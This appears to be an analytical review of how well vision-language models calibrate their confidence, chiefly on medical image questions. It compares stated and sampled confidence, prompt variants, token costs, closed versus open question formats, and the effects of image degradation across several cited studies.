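On open questions, sampled confidence is better calibrated than stated confidence for six of the eight models, and its mean error is 0.11 lower. Both methods have higher error on open questions than on closed ones, by an average of 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.12 for sampled confidence.

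On closed questions, the mean error is 0.024 lower for sampled confidence than for stated confidence, entirely because of LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Without that model, stated confidence has the lower mean error, by 0.002. The four-to-four count could also easily change, because the two methods are nearly tied on InternVL3-2B. If we use ECE instead of ACE, sampled confidence is slightly better for that model (0.181 against 0.190).

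Byun and colleagues base their conclusion on a chart that averages only the three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so LLaVA-NeXT-7B gets a third of the weight. The mean error of these three models on closed questions is 0.177 with sampling and 0.242 with the plain prompt, a much larger difference than across all eight models. Of the other two models in the chart, Qwen3-VL-8B does better with stated confidence and InternVL3-8B with sampled confidence.

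LLaVA-NeXT-7B probably does so badly because it states close to 100% confidence in almost every yes/no answer. Its accuracy on closed questions was 62.4% with sampling, and its ECE with the plain prompt was 0.376. If its accuracy was about the same with both prompts, the two figures add up to a mean stated confidence of 100%. Its sampled confidence averaged only 73%, because its answers often changed between runs.

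The Qwen models have the opposite problem. They almost always repeat the same answer, so sampling makes them look nearly certain. On closed questions, their mean sampled confidence was between 96% and 99%, while no other model exceeded 91%. On open questions, it was 92.5% for the 8B model and 93.6% for the 32B model. It was 81% for the 2B model, the only one of the three for which sampling is better on open questions. Apart from the tie for InternVL3-2B, stated confidence is better only where mean sampled confidence is above 92%.

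Qwen3-VL-32B was an extreme case on the yes/no questions from SLAKE. Its accuracy was 80.3%, but its mean sampled confidence was 1.000 to three decimal places, so twenty runs provided no more information than one. The sampling temperature may affect which method works better for the Qwen models.

In all three datasets, stated confidence is better on open questions for Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, and sampled confidence is better for every InternVL3 and LLaVA-NeXT model. Results on closed questions are less consistent. Stated confidence is better for two models on VQA-RAD, three on SLAKE and five on VQA-Med-2019, but VQA-Med-2019 has only 64 yes/no questions.

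The choice of model matters at least as much as the question format. On open questions, stated and sampled confidence are equally well calibrated on average for the Qwen3-VL family, while sampled confidence is better by 0.14 for InternVL3 and by 0.24 for LLaVA-NeXT. In seven of the eight models, sampled confidence does better relative to stated confidence on open questions than on closed ones. The exception is Qwen3-VL-8B, where stated confidence is ahead by almost the same amount in both formats. The largest of these models has 38 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger commercial models.

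### Telling right answers from wrong ones

The AUROC figures favor sampled confidence more consistently. The higher figure of each pair is in bold:

| Model | Closed, sampled | Closed, stated | Open, sampled | Open, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | **0.586** | 0.559 | **0.695** | 0.590 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.551 | **0.600** | 0.643 | **0.710** |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.521 | **0.596** | 0.641 | **0.702** |
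| InternVL3-2B | **0.693** | 0.599 | **0.782** | 0.543 |
| InternVL3-8B | **0.663** | 0.522 | **0.764** | 0.614 |
| InternVL3-38B | **0.662** | 0.626 | **0.740** | 0.656 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | **0.598** | 0.558 | **0.706** | 0.603 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | **0.618** | 0.580 | **0.645** | 0.613 |
| Mean | 0.612 | 0.580 | 0.702 | 0.629 |

In both formats, sampled confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does for six of the eight models. The exceptions are again Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B. They repeat the same answer so often that many of their right and wrong answers probably tie at a sampled confidence of 1.0, which pulls AUROC towards 0.5.

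For Qwen3-VL-2B on closed questions, stated confidence has the lower calibration error, but sampled confidence separates right answers from wrong ones slightly better.

Sampled confidence has a higher AUROC than stated confidence, by about 0.03 on closed questions and 0.07 on open ones. One likely reason for the smaller gap on closed questions is that sampled confidence can't fall below 0.5 on yes/no questions, which leaves it less room to separate reliable answers from unreliable ones.

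Another reason is that a model can repeat the same wrong answer to a yes/no question. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, call this "stable wrongness". They tested seven models of up to 8 billion parameters on yes/no questions from the same three datasets. Semantic entropy, which should rank yes/no answers much as sampled confidence does, had a mean AUROC of only 0.555, compared with 0.616 for self-judgement.

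That difference matters if a clinic wants to accept only the answers most likely to be right. Keeping errors to at most 10% of accepted answers, Wu and colleagues could accept an average of 14% of the answers with the sampling score and 31% with the self-judgement score. Self-judgement isn't quite the same as stated confidence, so this doesn't contradict the advantage of sampling in Byun and colleagues' results. But it suggests that repeating a yes/no question is a poor way to find a model's errors, and the sampled AUROC of 0.612 in the table above is not much better.

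### What the other prompts changed

This table gives the mean ACE for every method and the number of models for which it had a lower error than the plain prompt:

| Method | Mean ACE, closed | Better than plain | Mean ACE, open | Better than plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.21 | | 0.42 | |
| Reasoning prompt | 0.26 | 0 of 8 | 0.40 | 5 of 8 |
| Penalty prompt | 0.22 | 2 of 8 | 0.44 | 0 of 8 |
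| Top-three prompt | 0.28 | 2 of 8 | 0.36 | 6 of 8 |
| Two-step method | 0.25 | 2 of 8 | 0.84 | 0 of 7 |
| Phrase prompt | 0.39 | 0 of 8 | 0.46 | 6 of 8 |
| Basic sampling | 0.19 | 4 of 8 | 0.31 | 6 of 8 |
| Sampling with reasoning | 0.21 | 2 of 8 | 0.29 | 8 of 8 |

On closed questions, none of the five alternatives to the plain prompt improves the calibration of stated confidence for more than two models. The results on open questions are more mixed.

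Asking for reasoning first made stated confidence worse calibrated on closed questions for all eight models. It still helped one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, rank its answers. Its AUROC on closed questions rose from 0.600 to 0.733, the highest of any model and method on those questions.

When both methods include reasoning, sampled confidence is better calibrated than stated confidence for all eight models on open questions and for six on closed ones. On open questions, this reverses the result for the larger Qwen models, whose stated confidence was better calibrated without reasoning. With reasoning, Qwen3-VL-32B has an error of 0.215 for sampled confidence and 0.253 for stated confidence. Different chains of reasoning probably lead these models to different answers, which lowers their very high sampled confidence. For both LLaVA-NeXT models, however, reasoning made sampled confidence worse calibrated,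 raising the 7B model's error on open questions from 0.256 to 0.363.

The penalty prompt, which warns the model about punishment, had little effect. It never changed the error by more than 0.033, and on open questions it increased the error for every model.

**Three guesses.** On open questions, the top-three prompt produced the lowest error of any method, 0.149 for InternVL3-8B, down from 0.352 with the plain prompt. It also nearly halved the error of LLaVA-NeXT-34B, from 0.551 to 0.290. But it raised the error of Qwen3-VL-2B from 0.411 to 0.492 and that of Qwen3-VL-8B from 0.363 to 0.420. Byun and colleagues call this prompt an exception to their finding that prompts don't consistently help. However, the improvement in their three-model average comes entirely from InternVL3-8B, and the other two models together do slightly worse than with the plain prompt.

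Three guesses make little sense for a yes/no question, which has only two possible answers, and this may explain some very poor results on closed questions. InternVL3-38B's error rose from 0.164 to 0.406, and its AUROC fell to 0.294, so its wrong answers usually had higher confidence than its right ones.

The prompt may also make the answers less accurate. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, tested a related method on medical multiple-choice questions. This method prompts the model for several guesses in repeated runs and averages the confidence figures. With MedGemma-4B on the OmniMedVQA benchmark, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 45.9% and ECE rose from 0.146 to 0.403. The two changes are almost the same size, so the method seems to have made the model wrong more often without lowering its confidence to match. On a second benchmark, PMC-VQA, accuracy fell by 14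 points and ECE rose by 0.12.

Senoglu and colleagues had better results with SteerConf, which asks for confidence several times, using prompts that encourage different levels of caution, and combines the replies. It lowered MedGemma-4B's ECE on all three of their benchmarks and left accuracy almost unchanged. On PMC-VQA, ECE fell from 0.445 to 0.302 and AUROC rose from 0.533 to 0.615. But SteerConf needs repeated runs, so it loses the main practical advantage of stated confidence, which is that it can be obtained in a single run.

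The phrase prompt, which asks for confidence in phrases instead of numbers, slightly lowered the error on open questions for six of the eight models but raised it on closed questions for all eight. Some of the phrases are ambiguous after a "no". If a model answers "no" to "Is there a fracture?" and adds "almost certainly not", the phrase may mean that a fracture is very unlikely, but the conversion table turns it into 5% confidence in the answer. This could explain why the phrases work worse on yes/no questions, although Byun and colleagues don't test it.

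The result for InternVL3-2B on open questions must have another cause. Its error was 0.831, and the phrases convert to a confidence of at most 0.95. If this error is overconfidence, the model answered at most 12% of the questions correctly, although it answered 48% correctly with sampling. Its replies may not have followed the format closely enough for the scoring to work.

The two-step method, which asks for confidence in a separate question, appears to do very badly on open questions, with calibration errors between 0.74 and 0.91. The most likely explanation is a problem with the scoring. InternVL3-8B has an error of 0.906, and an overconfident model with that error can be right at most 9.4% of the time. With basic sampling, InternVL3-8B answered 53.7% of the open questions correctly. LLaVA-NeXT-34B has no two-step result because its measured accuracy was zero on all three datasets, although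 it got 35% right with sampling.

The wording of the first prompt could be responsible. It says only "Provide your answer", while every other prompt also specifies a format for a short answer. The token counts fit this explanation. On open questions, the two replies total about 168 tokens, and the second should need only a few for its percentage, so the first probably averages around 150, compared with 7 for a basic sampled answer. The judge may reject such a long reply even when it contains the right answer.

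This is an inference from the prompts and results, and Byun and colleagues don't discuss it. But the same method gives ordinary errors of 0.13 to 0.35 on closed questions, where no judge has to compare a paragraph with a short phrase. It even raised the AUROC on those questions from 0.522 to 0.688 for InternVL3-8B and from 0.558 to 0.683 for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. The results on open questions shouldn't count as evidence against asking for confidence separately until someone repeats the test with a prompt that asks for a short answer.

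### A second study of closed medical questions

An earlier study tested some of the same prompts, but only for stated confidence on closed questions. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, used 1,179 questions from VQA-RAD, SLAKE and an older medical dataset. Two of their four models, LLaVA-Med and MedVLM-R1, are medical models, and LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Molmo-7B are general ones. They also proposed a method of their own, which they compare to an interrogation. The table gives the ECE averaged over the three datasets:

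| Model | Plain | Penalty | Several guesses | Interrogation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The Molmo-7B averages here are recalculated from each dataset's figures, because the paper's printed averages for the plain and penalty prompts (0.28 and 0.31) don't match those figures.

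For LLaVA-NeXT-7B with the plain prompt, Du and colleagues found an ECE of 0.352 on VQA-RAD and 0.370 on SLAKE, close to the 0.357 and 0.377 that Byun and colleagues found. The penalty prompt again made little difference, and asking for several guesses again helped one model and harmed another.

The medical models LLaVA-Med and MedVLM-R1 had the highest and lowest ECE, respectively. Du and colleagues suggest, based on LLaVA-Med's result, that training on medical data may harm calibration, but MedVLM-R1's result doesn't fit that explanation. The paper doesn't give the models' accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the difference in ECE comes from some models being wrong more often.

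The interrogation has three steps:

1. The model answers the question and states its confidence after the warning about punishment.
2. A follow-up prompt challenges the answer or asks the model to explain it. In the version used for the main results, the prompt is a challenge.
3. A separate language model, Llama 3 8B, reads the question, the answer, the stated confidence and the model's response to the challenge, then assigns a new confidence. It doesn't see the image.

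This lowered ECE for every model, by about 40% on average. The separate model seems to account for most of the gain. Du and colleagues ran further tests of LLaVA-NeXT-7B on VQA-RAD after a reviewer asked for stronger comparisons. The plain prompt gave an ECE of 0.352. The challenge alone gave a worse ECE of 0.411, while the challenge with the separate model gave 0.192.

They also tested the penalty prompt without a challenge, apparently with the separate model still in place. This gave a lower ECE than the full method for LLaVA-Med (0.236 against 0.262) and Molmo-7B (0.155 against 0.198), but AUROC was about 0.50 for both, which is chance. The separate model could have lowered ECE by reducing confidence in right and wrong answers alike. Adding the challenge raised AUROC only slightly, to about 0.55, and required an extra round of questions.

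The study does not include sampled confidence. The reviewer suggested a comparison with Xiong and colleagues' method, which combines several guesses with repeated sampling. Du and colleagues replied that this would be unfair because their baselines use a single run. The comparison could still help a clinic choose a method, as long as it included the cost of running each one.

### What each method costs

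Sampling short answers is cheaper than it sounds. Byun and colleagues counted the tokens that the models write for each question:

| Method | Closed | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, one run | 26 | 40 |
| Reasoning prompt, one run | 138 | 141 |
| Top-three prompt, one run | 92 | 92 |
| Two-step method, two runs | 163 | 168 |
| Basic sampling, ten runs | 29 | 72 |
| Sampling with reasoning, ten runs | 1,462 | 1,445 |

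On closed questions, ten sampled answers take about as many tokens as one answer with a stated confidence. A sampled answer is often little more than "yes" or "no", while an answer with a stated confidence averages 26 tokens. On open questions, ten sampled answers take almost twice as many tokens as one answer with a stated confidence.

The calibration errors above come from twenty runs, which double these token counts to about 58 on closed questions and 144 on open ones. Byun and colleagues say that twenty basic samples use fewer tokens than one top-three reply, but this is true only for closed questions. They also estimate that ten to twenty runs are enough for stable results, so a user could probably halve the tokens without losing much.

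Sampling with reasoning uses about 20 times as many tokens as basic sampling on open questions and 50 times as many on closed ones. On open questions, reasoning lowers the mean calibration error only from 0.31 to 0.29. It may be worthwhile for Qwen3-VL-32B, whose error falls from 0.349 to 0.215, but it makes calibration worse for the LLaVA-NeXT models.

The table doesn't count processing the image and question for every run, although a server can do this once and reuse the result. It also leaves out grouping the answers to open questions, which can take up to 190 comparisons if all twenty differ. The runs don't depend on each other, so a hospital with enough computing capacity could do them all at once and wait hardly any longer than for a single answer.

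## Whether answer options or difficulty explain the difference between closed and open questions

In the medical comparison, both stated and sampled confidence had a larger mean calibration error on open questions than on yes/no questions. Byun and colleagues attribute the larger overconfidence gap on open questions to the lack of answer options, because "yes" and "no" constrain what a model can answer. Options might make a model's confidence better match its ability. They also let a model guess more answers correctly, which would shrink the gap even if its confidence stayed the same.

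### What guessing does to the overconfidence gap

Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers, guesses the rest at random and always states 90% confidence. On yes/no questions, half of its guesses are right, so its accuracy is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.70. In general, if $k$ is the share of answers it knows and $m$ the number of options,

$$\text{accuracy} = k + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

On an open question a blind guess is almost never right, so accuracy is simply $k$.

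The effect of answer options on sampled confidence depends on how the model guesses. If it guesses at random in each run, its answers to a yes/no question split about evenly, so its sampled confidence is close to 0.5, which matches its accuracy. On an open question, its guesses scatter over many answers, so both sampled confidence and accuracy fall towards zero. But if the model repeats the same wrong guess in every run, its sampled confidence is 1.0 in either format.

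| Format | Accuracy | Gap, stated 90% | Gap, sampled, guesses vary | Gap, sampled, guesses repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 0.70 | 0.20 | about 0 | 0.30 |
| Four options | 0.55 | 0.35 | about 0 | 0.45 |
| Ten options | 0.46 | 0.44 | about 0 | 0.54 |
| Open | 0.40 | 0.50 | about 0 | 0.60 |

The gaps of zero apply when there are many runs. With twenty runs, if a model picks between two answers at random, the more common answer has an average share of 0.59, which produces a gap of about 0.05 on yes/no questions.

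The gap for stated confidence grows from 0.20 to 0.50, although the model knows the same amount in every row and is equally bad at judging what it knows. Most of the increase comes between two options and ten, so the gap on a ten-option test is close to the gap on an open one. The effect is smaller on easier questions. If the model knew 80% of the answers, the gap would differ by only 0.10 between yes/no and open questions.

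This model is more overconfident on open questions, and people who rely on its open answers will see more confident errors. A calibrated model would state 50% for a guess between "yes" and "no" and almost 0% for an open guess, so stating 90% for both is a worse mistake on the open question. But this doesn't show that removing the options made the model worse at distinguishing questions it can answer from ones where it guesses.

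Guessing affects AUROC in the opposite direction. Suppose a model can answer 40% of the questions and guesses on the rest, and its stated confidence is 90% when it can answer and 50% when it guesses. If all its guesses on open questions are wrong, every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and AUROC is 1.0. On yes/no questions, half the guesses are right, so 30 of every 100 answers are right guesses with the same confidence as the 30 wrong ones, and AUROC falls to 0.79. This may partly explain why both methods had a lower AUROC on the closed medical questions than on the open ones.

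In practice, the larger Qwen3-VL models are closer to the last column of the table, since they repeat nearly all their answers even on open questions. Models whose answers vary more fall between the last two columns. An open format can therefore make sampled confidence look much worse or hardly change it, depending on the model.

### Open questions with several right answers

Sampled confidence can also be too low on open questions, because some have more than one right answer. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, give the example of asking for an over-the-counter headache drug. Of twenty sampled answers, six are acetaminophen, twelve are ibuprofen and two are wrong. Eighteen are right, but sampled confidence is only 0.30 for acetaminophen and 0.60 for ibuprofen.

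They tested this on 12,000 text-only questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. The questions use the same templates and differ in details such as the range of years, so that a question might ask for one person who won a certain prize within a short or a long period. These are the results for LLaMA-3.1-70B:

| Correct answers | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Sampled confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
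| 1 | 48.0% | 94.8% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 94.7% | 48.9% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 93.1% | 40.2% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 92.3% | 35.9% |

Sampled confidence is only 3 points above accuracy when a question has one correct answer, but 26 points below when it has six, so the model looks badly underconfident even though it is right more often. Stated confidence hardly changes, and the amount by which it exceeds accuracy shrinks from 47 to 31 points because accuracy rises.

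Sampled confidence fell almost three times as much for the 70-billion-parameter model as for the 8-billion one (0.154 against 0.056). Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger model knows more of the correct answers and so switches between them more often. The same could happen when a question asks for one abnormality and the scan shows two, but not with a yes/no question.

### The same questions with and without options

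The best way to isolate the effect of answer options is to ask the same questions with and without them. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) did this with nine language models, using only text. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, four Llama models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen-qwq-32B, all of which have since been replaced by newer ones.

The 8,248 factual questions consisted of all 4,326 from the deliberately hard SimpleQA, 2,922 from FaVIQ and 1,000 from the easier TriviaQA. In the open version, the model gave an answer and a confidence figure. In the closed version, it also saw the correct answer and three wrong ones in random order. GPT-4o-mini wrote the wrong options and judged the answers.

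Averaged over the nine models, the results are:

| Question set | Accuracy, open | Accuracy, four options | ECE, open | ECE, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 11.9% | 53.1% | 0.699 | 0.266 |
| FaVIQ | 42.6% | 68.7% | 0.477 | 0.185 |
| TriviaQA | 78.9% | 87.4% | 0.130 | 0.074 |

Answer options lowered ECE on all three sets. On SimpleQA, ECE fell by 0.433 and accuracy rose by 0.413, so higher accuracy can explain nearly all of the improvement. Chhikara took the idea of adding options from psychology, where people become less overconfident if they consider alternatives before deciding. If options worked the same way on language models, the models should state lower confidence with options. But accuracy plus ECE, which is the highest that mean confidence can be, hardly changed, going from 82% to 80% on SimpleQA and from 90% to 87% on FaVIQ. Llama 4 Scout may even have become more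 confident with options, as its accuracy plus ECE on SimpleQA rose from 70% to 79%.

These sums are uncertain by a few points because the models sometimes refused to answer. On the open SimpleQA questions, refusals ranged from 4% for Qwen-qwq-32B to 33% for Gemma2-9B. With options, no model refused more than 2% of the questions. The open figures therefore depend much more than the closed ones on whether a refusal counts as an error or is excluded.

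Random guessing alone can't account for the rise in accuracy. GPT-4o got 35.1% of the open SimpleQA questions right, so the formula predicts 51.4% with four options, but the model reached 73.4%. In 26 of the 27 combinations of model and question set, accuracy with options was higher than predicted. The models probably recognized some answers that they couldn't recall, or ruled out wrong options because GPT-4o-mini had made them too easy to eliminate. Options sometimes hurt as well. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o corrected 1,569 wrong answers when it saw the options but missed 137 questions that it had answered correctly without them.

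On TriviaQA, adding answer options raised ECE slightly for two models, from 0.071 to 0.083 for GPT-4o and from 0.025 to 0.048 for GPT-4-turbo. Chhikara suggests that options inflate confidence on easy questions, but GPT-4o's results don't support this. With options, it got only 4.5% of the questions wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.045 of its ECE, and underconfidence must account for at least 0.038. Its accuracy probably rose by more than its confidence did.

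### Difficulty has a large effect within a single format

In the same data, ECE varied widely even when the format stayed the same. On open questions, the average ECE was 0.699 on SimpleQA and 0.130 on TriviaQA. Accuracy was 67 points lower on SimpleQA, the harder set. The models also stated lower confidence on it, but their mean confidence was at most about 10 points lower.

Senoglu and colleagues provide a similar comparison with medical images, where every question is multiple choice. These are MedGemma-4B's results when it simply states its confidence:

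| Benchmark | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 70.5% | 0.146 | 0.628 |
| PMC-VQA | 45.5% | 0.445 | 0.533 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.8% | 0.656 | 0.486 |

ECE rises by 0.51 from the easiest benchmark to the hardest, more than twice the 0.21 difference that Byun and colleagues found between closed and open questions for stated confidence. Accuracy plus ECE is between 85% and 90% on all three benchmarks, so MedGemma's confidence probably changed little while its accuracy fell by two thirds. The presence of options can't explain the rise in ECE, but difficulty may not be the only cause, because the benchmarks also differ in subject and sources.

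How well confidence ranks answers also varies within one format. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested self-judgement on two sets of text-only multiple-choice questions. Qwen-7B's AUROC was 0.886 on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult reasoning questions, and 0.667 on TruthfulQA. A model that has learned one of the popular misconceptions TruthfulQA tests may well accept it again when asked to check its answer.

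### Image questions in both formats

No published experiment appears to put the same image questions to a VLM with and without options and compare its confidence, but the materials for one exist. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) describes open versions of three multiple-choice image benchmarks (A-OKVQA, HRBench-4K and V\*Bench). V\*Bench already had open reference answers. For the other two, a language model turned each correct option into a plain answer, with instructions to add no information and remove any trace of the options. *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (2025) instead adds plausible wrong options to open questions. Both papers focus on scoring a model's answers reliably.

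The nearest thing to a comparison of formats for images is in the results of Xuan and colleagues, although it uses different questions for each format. The four OpenAI models in the main comparison had similar accuracy on the ten-option MMMU-Pro and the open Visual SimpleQA:

| Model | Accuracy, ten options | Accuracy, open | ECE, ten options | ECE, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% | 73.6% | 0.047 | 0.085 |
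| o1 | 70.4% | 70.6% | 0.245 | 0.145 |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 66.5% | 0.174 | 0.069 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 67.1% | 0.321 | 0.275 |

Three of the four models were better calibrated on the open questions. So were three of the other six, even though all six were less accurate on those questions. If open questions always caused more overconfidence, most of these models should have had a higher ECE on Visual SimpleQA.

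This is still weak evidence that open questions are harmless. With ten options, GPT-4.1 would gain only about 4 points of accuracy from lucky guesses, so we can conclude little from the comparison about yes/no questions, where guessing matters most. The benchmarks also test very different things, since MMMU-Pro requires reasoning about academic material and Visual SimpleQA tests factual knowledge.

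Refusals can also affect the comparison, because Xuan and colleagues computed ECE on Visual SimpleQA only from the questions that a model attempted. Suppose a model gets 35 of 100 questions right and always states 90% confidence, so the gap between its confidence and accuracy is 0.55. If it declines 30 of the questions it would have got wrong, it is right on 35 of 70 and the gap falls to 0.40. Multiple-choice questions probably lead to fewer refusals, as they did in Chhikara's experiment, so leaving out refusals could make the open questions look better calibrated.

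A comparison at equal accuracy can also mislead when the questions differ. In Chhikara's data, GPT-4o-mini had almost the same accuracy on FaVIQ without options (47.2%) as on SimpleQA with them (47.4%), but its ECE was 0.426 on FaVIQ and 0.320 on SimpleQA. This difference seems to come from the questions rather than the options, because the model's stated confidence was probably lower on SimpleQA than on FaVIQ with or without options.

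### What counts as closed

The word "closed" covers formats with very different chances of a lucky guess:

| Study | Closed questions | Chance of guessing right | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byun and colleagues | Yes/no | 50% | All others, including some either/or questions |
| Chhikara | Four options | 25% | The same questions without options |
| Xuan and colleagues | Ten options | 10% | Different questions with short factual answers |

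By the earlier arithmetic, the same model could have a gap of 0.20 on one study's closed questions and 0.44 on another's. The number of options may also matter in other ways. *Self-Ensemble* reports that language models given many options tend to be underconfident in their right answers and overconfident in their wrong ones.

Open questions also vary in how easy they are to guess. "In what plane was this scan taken?" has no listed options, but a model can be right a third of the time by guessing among the three standard planes. A question about an abnormality could have hundreds of plausible answers. An either/or question includes both options, so a guess is right half the time even if the dataset labels it as open.

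Many studies don't report the two formats separately. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Confidence*, give one overall result for SLAKE and an average across six other medical sets, one of which, VQA-Med-2019, contributes only its closed questions. They list uneven behavior between open and closed questions among the problems they leave unresolved.

### How far guessing explains the medical results

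The closed and open questions in the medical datasets differ in content as well as format. A yes/no question might be whether a scan shows a fracture, while an open one might be which organ is abnormal. Byun and colleagues pooled the three datasets within each format, which evens out differences between datasets but doesn't match closed questions with comparable open ones. Their comparison therefore mixes the effects of guessing, subject matter, difficulty and the judge's errors on open answers.

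The yes/no questions may be no easier than the open ones once lucky guesses are removed. With sampling, InternVL3-8B was right on 61.8% of all the questions and 53.7% of the open ones, which implies about 78% on the yes/no questions. If half of its blind guesses on those were right, it answered about 56% of them correctly without guessing, only slightly more than on the open questions. The same calculation gives LLaVA-NeXT-7B 25% on the yes/no questions, compared with 34% on the open ones. However, a few of the open answers must be lucky guesses too.

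InternVL3-8B's accuracy falls by 24 points, which is more than the 0.18 rise in its calibration error for stated confidence. Guessing could account for the whole rise, even if the model is equally good at estimating whether its answers are correct on both types of question. This is only an estimate, because real guesses are rarely random and the accuracy figures come from sampling, not from the prompt that asked for stated confidence.

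Open questions increase overconfidence in a limited sense, because removing the options makes models wrong more often while their stated confidence, in text-only tests, barely falls. A developer who measures the gap between confidence and accuracy on yes/no questions will probably underestimate it for a product that gives open answers. But there is no good evidence that writing an answer freely makes a VLM worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. The effect on sampled confidence is even less certain, since Chhikara tested only stated confidence.

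A better test would ask the same models the same image questions in yes/no form, with four options, with ten options and with no options. It would report mean confidence, accuracy and ECE separately, and count refusals the same way in every format. If confidence stayed level while accuracy fell, the models would be failing to adjust for the loss of lucky guesses and helpful options. If confidence rose when the options were removed, having the models answer in their own words would be a likely cause.

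## How confidence responds to degraded images and altered reasoning

If a model's stated confidence reflects how well it can process an image and work out the answer, that confidence should fall when someone blurs the image or inserts an error into the reasoning. Researchers have tested both changes, but most of their experiments measure only stated confidence, not sampled confidence, and many use small models.

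### Food photographs in poor light

M M Asif Ferdous ran the simplest of these tests in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*. Qwen2-VL-2B had to identify the food in 100 photographs, choosing from four dishes each time. Ferdous gave the model each photograph undamaged and with six kinds of damage (JPEG compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilt and loss of resolution) at three strengths each, for a total of 19 conditions. The model stated a confidence with each answer, and Ferdous also computed its token-based confidence, the mean probability of the answer's tokens.

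| Condition | Accuracy | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strongest motion blur | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Strongest loss of resolution | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Strongest glare | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Medium low light | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strongest low light | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Mean stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions. In the strongest low-light condition, the photographs had 15% of their original brightness and added noise. The model's accuracy was slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but its mean stated confidence was still 87%.

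Token-based confidence ranked the answers much better, with an AUROC of at least 0.92 in 13 of the 17 conditions that had errors. The exceptions were the three levels of glare and the most severe low-light condition.

Most of these AUROC figures depend on very few errors. An accuracy of 0.99 means one wrong answer, so the AUROC only shows where that answer ranks among the 99 right ones. The model made 78 errors in the strongest low light and about 65 in the other 18 conditions combined. Ferdous calls the advantage of token-based confidence statistically robust in four conditions because the confidence intervals don't overlap, but each of those conditions has only one error. Ferdous resampled the same 100 answers to calculate the intervals, which can't show how a different wrong answer would have ranked. The evidence is better in four other conditions, including the strongest motion blur and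 the medium low light, because each has five to eight errors and the intervals still don't overlap.

The low AUROC in the strongest low light is probably due to guessing, since Qwen2-VL-2B got only 22% right with four options. No confidence measure can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have an AUROC near 0.5 there, but it would state about 25% confidence. Qwen2-VL-2B failed because its confidence stayed high. Its stated confidence fell by 0.03 and its token-based confidence by 0.06, while its accuracy fell by 0.77.

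Ferdous acknowledges that the prompt may partly explain why stated confidence stayed constant. It contained a sample reply with a confidence of 85, and a small model may stay close to the example. Two prompts without the example produced no readable confidence in five trials each. A second model, SmolVLM, gave a readable figure in only one of fifteen trials, so the finding on stated confidence comes from one model and one prompt. SmolVLM's token-based confidence, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.96, ranked answers less well than Qwen's.

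The multiple-choice format also favors token-based confidence, because the options fix the wording of the answer. It gives the model no way to indicate that the picture is too dark to identify anything.

### Commercial models and the option to refuse

Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, counted how often models refused open questions. They tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, all now long out of date, on 36 easy questions about everyday photographs and 29 hard ones from Japanese Uncertain Scenes. They added noise, blur or JPEG compression to the images at five strengths and checked every answer by hand.

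On the easy questions, accuracy fell slightly as the images became more degraded, while mean confidence stayed roughly level. On the hard questions, accuracy fell further, and the overconfidence gap widened for all three models. GPT-4V correctly found a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. After the researchers added mild noise to the image, it said there was nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence.

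Stated confidence sometimes fell when images were blurrier. When Claude 3 Opus was asked where a photo of a bridge in Kyoto was taken, it stated up to 90% confidence on the clearer versions and 60% on the most blurred one. One of its answers for the blurred versions was Lake Como in Italy, so even the lower figures were too high.

Borszukovszki and colleagues left refusals out of both accuracy and mean confidence, so mean confidence can stay flat even when a model responds to the damage. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on all 30 questions about clear images. With heavy blur, it refuses to answer 10 and states 90% on the other 20. Mean confidence is still 90%, but it would be 60% if each refusal counted as 0%.

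GPT-4V had the lowest ECE and refused blurred images much more often than the other two models. But all three refused noisy images at similar rates and still differed in calibration, so refusals explain only part of GPT-4V's advantage. Borszukovszki adds in *Know what you don't know*, the thesis behind the paper, that the models recognized blur more often than noise and sometimes mistook a noisy photograph for a pointillist painting.

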